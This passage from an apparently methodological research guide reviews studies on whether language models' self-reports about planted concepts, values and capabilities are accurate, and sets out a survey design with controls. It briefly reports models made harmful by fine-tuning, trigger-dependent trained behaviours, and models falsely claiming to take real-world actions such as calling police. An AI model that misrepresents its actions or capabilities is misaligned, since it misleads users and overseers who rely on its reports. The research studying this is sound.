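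A vaguer question worked much worse. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an insertion and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an insertion suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A researcher who used this question without control trials would have reported twice the detection rate of the original experiment, mostly from answers that had little to do with the inserted concept.

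### The same insertion under different questions

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran the most systematic test of how format affects what models report about a planted state. They kept the insertion the same and varied the question for two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. They also varied the conversation's layout for Gemma.

| What changed | Result |
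|---|---|
| Nothing, or an offer to discuss another concept, or a warning that insertions are rare | Moderate detection and no false alarms |
| The answer had to follow a fixed "Detection: Yes/No" form | Gemma's detection fell, but Qwen's did not |
| The prompt didn't explain the experiment, or described insertions as "strong associations" | Fewer hits and more false alarms |
| The conversation had no roles, reversed roles or the wrong layout | Lower detection, still without false alarms |
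| The question was part of a story, or of a dialogue between named characters | Reports of insertions that had not happened |

The researchers call the ability robust, with no false alarms across diverse prompts and dialogue formats. That is true of most of the versions, but not of the vague questions or the stories. The fixed answer form is the clearest case of an insensitive format, because Gemma reported fewer insertions with it even though the planted state was the same.

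Training also affects sensitivity. Assistants often learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this suppressed correct reports. When they removed the internal pattern associated with refusals from Gemma, its hit rate at a lower insertion strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common the state is. If half of all cases contain an insertion, a "yes" from the altered model is right about 90% of the time:

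0.638 / (0.638 + 0.073) = 0.90

If only one case in a hundred contains one, it is right about 8% of the time:

(0.638 × 0.01) / (0.638 × 0.01 + 0.073 × 0.99) = 0.08

Hit rates need to be compared with results from control trials. The base version of Gemma reported an insertion in about 40% of the trials that had one and in 42.3% of the trials that had none, so its higher hit rate than the assistant's 10.8% doesn't show that it was better at detecting insertions.

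A model can correctly report that a concept was planted and still misidentify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of insertions, counting only coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. The automatic scorer was lenient, so the 13.9% may be too high. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". With nothing inserted, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, but only 2.4% when asked to pick a random one. The open-ended part of the question seems to have drawn out a stock answer, while answers to the yes-or-no part carried some information about the insertion.

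Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions whose correct answer was no. At many layers, an insertion led the models to report an insertion in another model about as often as in themselves. At one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own insertions more often than either, so some detection remains after subtracting this bias toward yes, but much less than the raw rate.

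The permitted answers also affect what models report. Singh and colleagues added trials in which nothing was inserted but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only that something had been inserted or that nothing had, they often reported an insertion in these trials. Adding a third option, for manipulation through the text, did not solve the problem. Llama performed near chance and chose "insertion" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". A "yes" in the original format may therefore mean only that something seems unusual.

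Models may still be able to tell the two apart. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept he had inserted while they read it. Singh and colleagues did not test Claude, and they expect that training could teach models the distinction.

A model's sampled answer can also be "no" when its layers carry a signal of the insertion. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama answered "no" despite an insertion, their middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" far more than in trials without an insertion, and later layers suppressed this signal. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) also uses the probabilities of possible answers to look for weak signals that the sampled answers may not show.

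### Values expressed with and without an instruction

Atkinson and colleagues compared the mechanisms behind choices and reports. Han, Lim and colleagues (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, 2026) asked a related question about values that models acquire in ordinary training. They gave small and mid-sized open models real user queries, once without further instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers took the average hidden state of answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average of those that didn't.

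For each value, the patterns for spontaneous and instructed expression partly overlapped, and adding either one to a model's hidden states made the model express that value more. The part found only in the spontaneous pattern made the wording of answers more varied. The part found only in the instructed pattern made models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation.

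This suggests that a procedure that assigns a value to a model measures obedience as well as the value, although this is not a comparison of two question formats and nobody planted the values. Some of the differences that Ye and colleagues found between their role-playing subjects may therefore reflect how strongly models follow an instruction to adopt a value. The shared part is a reason not to dismiss those results altogether.

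### Limits of planted answers

The biggest doubt about trained-in traits is whether the training also taught the model to report them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that one very small trained change is enough to make a model describe its new behaviour, and that adding a single fixed pattern to the hidden states reproduces the full effect. A constant push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and call itself bold, without the model examining anything. The report would then be accurate only because the same push affected both answers.

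*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models made harmful by fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful than before, then as less harmful after corrective training. The ratings followed the behaviour in both directions, which is useful to a developer, but self-knowledge and a general shift in the character the model plays could explain this equally well.

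Researchers can also train a model to report planted states. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to name inserted concepts, including some that were absent from its training. Such a model can be used to test a question, because a question that cannot detect a state in a model trained to report it is unlikely to detect one in other models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses a trained model this way, and cautions that that model's success is not evidence about introspection in the eight other models tested.

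Traits that models acquire in ordinary training may also be harder to report than planted ones. A planted trait is usually narrow and consistent, whereas an assistant's caution may appear only in certain situations. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), earlier research found that self-reports weaken when a trained behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. A model also has no stock answer about Macbeth's taste in flats, but its training has probably included many examples of what an assistant should say about honesty or shutdown.

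When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report planted weights, the models also became better at reporting the weights behind choices that fine-tuning hadn't shaped, which is some evidence that the skill carries over. But these were also numerical weights in consumer-style decisions, and the experiment did not test values on which the model has learned a flattering answer.

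## Designing a survey or evaluation that can tell the two apart

Researchers who can't retrain a model or alter its hidden states can't plant a known answer in it. They can still compare the abilities it reports with its performance, so a study of capabilities makes a good example. Suppose a researcher asks six models to list, name and group their capabilities, and wants to know which results reflect real structure. The sizes and call counts below are illustrative, and researchers should adjust them after a pilot.

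### Defining the claim

The study could support at least three claims: that model A is better at translation than at geometry, that its relative strength in translation is greater than model B's, or that its capabilities fall into a few natural groups. If the format favours translation equally for every model, that bias would undermine the first claim but cancel out of the second. The third depends on whether the groups are stable.

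The researcher should write down the claim, the result that would count against it, and the formats that count as versions of the same question. Hung did this for each of his hypotheses. He also committed to reporting a null result if his main figure fell within the range that simulated data produced.

### Choosing the items and formats

Each model first lists its capabilities in 40 separate conversations. Half of the prompts ask for ten capabilities and half for thirty, because the length of a list affects what appears on it. The researcher merges different names for the same capability and adds capabilities from users' requests that no model mentioned. The researcher then adds 10 fictitious capabilities to the resulting 40 real ones.

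New questions are safer than published ones. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires and found that models had memorised items and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

The models then answer questions about all 50 capabilities in four formats:

| Format | Question | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Can you do this reliably? | 50 capabilities × 8 versions = 400 |
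| Estimate | How many of 100 such tasks would you get right? | 50 capabilities × 8 wordings = 400 |
| Comparison | Which of these two are you better at? | 200 pairs × 2 orders = 400 |
| Delegation | Would you attempt this task or hand it over? | 50 capabilities × 8 tasks = 400 |

These formats require different kinds of answer. In Hung's study, only similar formats produced results that agreed well, so a second yes-or-no question would add little. The eight yes-or-no versions cover every combination of wording, option order and letter meaning, as in Huang's study of moral dilemmas. A single correction for order would not work for every model, because Chetvergov and colleagues found position effects in all 18 configurations with enough data, but ten favoured the first option and eight favoured the second.

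Testing six models in two complete rounds requires 19,200 calls. The second round lets the researcher separate noise from a format effect. After that, new formats are usually a better use of money than more rounds. If the researcher finishes each round before starting the next, as Hung did, a study that runs out of money loses a whole round instead of having gaps throughout the data.

### Exclusions and refusals

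The researcher should also decide in advance which answers to exclude. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts using one part of their data, fixed them, and then ran the main test once on the rest. This prevents a researcher from trying several prompts and reporting the one with the most interesting result.

The results should include refusals because they depend on the format as well as the model. Before scoring, Hung sorted every response into categories such as valid, evasive, hedged, refused and malformed. When he asked for an exchange rate, 71.9% of responses were usable, compared with 92.3% when he described costs in words. If he had deleted the rest, he would have been comparing the two formats on different mixtures of models and outcomes.

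A screening test can miss models that often fail to give usable answers. Hung screened each model with 50 questions and accepted any that engaged with at least half of them. All eight passed, but in the main study Claude gave usable answers only 63.3% of the time and Hermes 3 only 37.1%. A better screening test would include every question format planned for the main study.

Chetvergov and colleagues reported a result for a collection of dilemmas only if at least 80% of the answers were usable. They treated anything below that as unmeasured rather than as showing no effect. The same minimum would suit this study. If only two of the four formats meet it, the researcher can still make a claim about those two.

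A model can give usable answers that carry no information, for example by saying "yes" to everything. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapts scales that clinical psychologists use to detect such response styles. It found that a model's confidence answers contained information about individual questions if the model passed these checks, but not if it failed. Passing shows that the answers are informative, but not that the model is introspecting.

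### Scoring the answers and testing performance

The scorers should not know which model wrote an answer, or whether the question was about the model itself. At least two scorers, preferably models from different companies, should score each free-text answer, and people should check a sample.

How much scorers agree depends on the task. In Huang's study, two families of models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions both had scored, but deciding whether an answer approves of an action is fairly simple. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) studied a harder case, in which models claimed to be taking real-world actions they could not take, such as calling the police. An automatic classifier's agreement with human labels ranged from about 70% to 95%, and its performance differed considerably between models. Such a scorer could make two models that behave identically appear different. Two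 people therefore recoded all the responses and agreed on 98% before discussing the rest.

To measure performance, the researcher gives each model 100 tasks for each real capability, or 24,000 tasks in total. If a model's true success rate is 70%, the measured rate will usually be within nine percentage points of it. With 25 tasks, the margin would be 18 points. Software should be able to check the answers. People who have not seen the self-reports should confirm that each task fits its capability, because a task called "logical reasoning" may mostly test whether the model can follow a complicated layout.

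The researcher can then correlate each format's answers with the success rates to see which format was most accurate.

### Fictitious capabilities

Over-claiming is the tendency to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) had people rate their familiarity with 150 names, events, products and other items, 30 of which were fictitious. Comparing the answers to real and fictitious items separates what people know from how readily they claim knowledge.

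*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for these two quantities and applies them to models' decisions about when to act:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The hit rate is the share of real capabilities that the model claims, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fictitious ones. A negative criterion means that the model claims things readily. Two invented models show why both numbers matter:

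| | Real capabilities claimed | Fictitious capabilities claimed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |

Model A claims half as many real capabilities again as model B, but it is no better at telling real ones from fictitious ones.

In a preliminary study of 44 students by Paulhus and a colleague, sensitivity correlated 0.48 with an IQ test, while readiness to claim correlated 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. The over-claiming measure remained valid when people knew that some items were fictitious and when they were told to make a good impression. Whether over-claiming reflects someone's character is less certain. Paulhus and colleagues linked it to other measures of self-enhancement, but a later study, *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, found no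 link with a group of traits that includes narcissism. For models too, it is safer to treat over-claiming as a bias in the answers than as evidence of vanity.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on fictitious concepts, though not on fictitious capabilities. Its terms combine parts of real terms and names, as in "entermolecule chemistry", and none appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to reject about 6% of a sample of the terms when asked whether they existed, but about 42% when asked what they meant. A survey should therefore include fictitious capabilities in every question format, since a low false-alarm rate in one may not hold in another.

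The real items also matter. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were among the models least likely to invent information about fictitious concepts, but they also tended to decline more questions about common real concepts. Across models and question types, the rate of declining questions about fictitious concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare real concepts, but only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Answers about fictitious capabilities are therefore probably a better guide to a model's claims about obscure skills than to its claims about everyday ones.

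Fictitious skills are harder to write than fictitious concepts. A model asked whether it can do "contrastive tone mapping" might guess a sensible meaning and do it well. A named statistical method that doesn't exist would make a better test, and so would an action the software can't perform, such as making a phone call.

If models claim nearly all the real capabilities, differences in sensitivity reflect only the false alarms, as *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about its own results. The researcher should then report the false-alarm rate directly. Ten fictitious items are too few to show that a model almost never over-claims, because the formulas don't work with a false-alarm rate of zero and the usual correction turns 0 out of 10 into 4.5%.

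### Shuffled and simulated data

Some agreement between formats will arise by chance. The researcher can estimate how much by shuffling the capability names within one format a thousand times and recalculating the agreement each time. Chetvergov and colleagues did something similar when they compared the values in a model's ratings with those in its free answers. Pairing the two by situation rather than at random raised their similarity by a median of only 0.07 on a measure with a maximum of 1.

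Simulated data with no format effect, like Hung's, show how much disagreement noise alone could cause. The simulation needs the same numbers of models, formats and questions as the real study, because a smaller study will usually produce more false disagreement.

Real structure should produce more agreement than the shuffled data, and a format effect should produce more disagreement than the simulated data. Both can be present. If neither comparison gives a clear result, the study is probably too small.

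A simple statistical model can also provide a baseline. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked 37 language models to answer a questionnaire as particular people would. The best only matched a statistical model that used no language model and was fitted to other people's answers.

### Testing whether the groups are stable

To test the groups, the researcher randomly splits each model's 40 lists in half and makes a separate set of capabilities from each half. The model then sorts each set into groups in 20 new conversations, with the names in random order. Software combines these sorts into one grouping for each half, based on how often the model grouped capabilities together.

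The adjusted Rand index measures how well the two groupings agree beyond chance:

(*T* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*T* is the number of pairs of capabilities that are together in both groupings, and *M* is the average of the two groupings' separate counts of pairs that are together. *E* is the value of *T* expected by chance, which is the product of those two counts divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

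For example, the two halves might produce these groups:

| First half | Second half |
|---|---|
| Summarising, translating, editing, letter writing | Summarising, translating, editing, letter writing |
| Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, **statistics** | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, **algorithm design** |
| Debugging, testing, web design, **algorithm design** | Debugging, testing, web design, **statistics** |

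Twelve capabilities make 66 pairs. Each grouping puts 18 pairs together, and 12 of these are the same in both. By chance, 18 × 18/66 = 4.9 would be the same, so the index is

(12 − 4.9) / (18 − 4.9) = 0.54

Without the correction for chance, the groupings agree on 54 of the 66 pairs, or 82%. However, 42 of those 54 are pairs that both groupings separate, which often happens by chance when there are several small groups.

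The index covers only capabilities that appear in both halves, so the researcher should also report how many appear in just one. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022) point out in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* that large groups dominate the index. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs, while a group of four contains six. The score can therefore be high even when small groups change completely, so the researcher should also check each group separately.

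A stable grouping can still be wrong. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) gives the example of data with three real groups, two of them close together. An algorithm that has to find two groups will merge the close pair every time. Stability also tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even in data with no groups, so it helps to run the same procedure on scrambled data and compare the results. It also helps to change the permitted number of groups. *From Images to Tasks* (2026) repeated its classification of capabilities three times with a limit of 10 categories and three times with a limit of 20.

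The researcher needs to repeat the whole process, including listing the categories. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) found that a fixed set of categories made later analyses of customer feedback more stable, but cautioned that rebuilding the categories could bring the instability back. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) rebuilt its categories of reasoning five times, and most themes appeared in at least four of the runs. However, the same language model named the categories each time, so its habits could have affected every run.

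### What each control costs

| Control | False explanation it removes | What it leaves open | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders and labels | The model favours a word, letter or position | Other effects of the format | 6,600 |
| Another format of a different kind | One format produced the result | The formats may share a learned self-description | 4,800 per format |
| Fictitious capabilities | The model claims whatever the question mentions | Whether its claims about real capabilities are accurate | 3,840 |
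| The same questions about AI assistants in general | The model is describing a typical assistant | Whether a difference is self-knowledge or flattery | 19,200 |
| A second scorer | One scorer's errors produced the result | Errors that both scorers make | 240 |
| Shuffled data | The formats agree by chance | Whether they agree because of a shared bias | 0 |
| Simulated data | Noise looks like a format effect | Why the formats disagree | 0 |
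| Split lists and repeated sorting | The groups came from a single run | Whether stable groups are the right ones | 480 |
| Measured performance | A consistent self-report is false | Whether the tasks represent the capability | 24,000 |

The first three rows count parts of the same 19,200 calls. The whole study needs about 63,000 calls, plus any for scoring. A researcher who can't afford that could ask the questions about AI assistants in only two of the formats. Dropping the performance tests would save more, but the study could then show only how models describe themselves.

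### Deciding what a result supports

The researcher can apply these rules in order, with the thresholds fixed in advance:

1. **No claim.** Fewer than 80% of the answers in a format are usable, or the model claims fictitious capabilities about as readily as real ones.
2. **A claim about the model under one format.** The answers are repeatable in that format, with order and labels balanced, but agree with the other formats no better than shuffled data would. The report should name the format, as in "model A ranks debugging first when it compares capabilities in pairs".
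3. **A claim about AI assistants in general.** The formats agree, but the model's answers about assistants in general, or other models' answers about themselves, predict its performance as well as its own self-report does.
4. **A claim about the model.** The formats agree, and the model's self-report predicts its performance better than either of those alternatives.

A model might describe itself as an excellent translator in every question format, describe other assistants differently, and still translate badly. The researcher can then report that the model's self-description is stable, but not that the model translates well.

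Under the third rule, the researcher should also call a failure to find a difference inconclusive unless the interval for the difference is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful advantage for self-report. With 40 capabilities, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.7, so one model's results may not show whether its self-report beats the alternatives.

### Traits that depend on the context

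Requiring formats to agree might discard traits that are real but appear only in certain situations. For example, a person can be talkative with friends and quiet at work, and an average of the two would not describe how they behave in either setting.

In one example from Lee's study, Claude Sonnet 5 played an assistant in a bar where one customer had injured another. When the victim described what had happened, the model falsely claimed a power to act in 1% of sessions. When both customers argued in the conversation, it did so in 99%. But in similar arguments between romantic partners, the figure was 10% or less. An evaluator who required the same result in every scenario would miss a strong and repeatable pattern.

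Under the second rule, the researcher would keep this result but state the situation as part of the claim. The researcher can then test the narrower claim in new situations of the same kind, using several formats in each. Lee repeated the comparison in other service settings. Across the service scenarios combined, all eight models made more false claims in arguments than in one person's account. Lee did not test whether the pattern holds in other formats, such as asking the models to predict what they would do.

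Researchers can abuse this exception, because after seeing the results they can invent a context to explain almost any disagreement. A claim about context is much stronger if the researcher states it first and then confirms it with new data.

Claims about ability need less agreement across prompts than claims about preferences. If a model can reliably fix a program only when the prompt tells it to work step by step, it still has that ability, whatever it said in the survey. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because a prompt that nobody tried might have worked.
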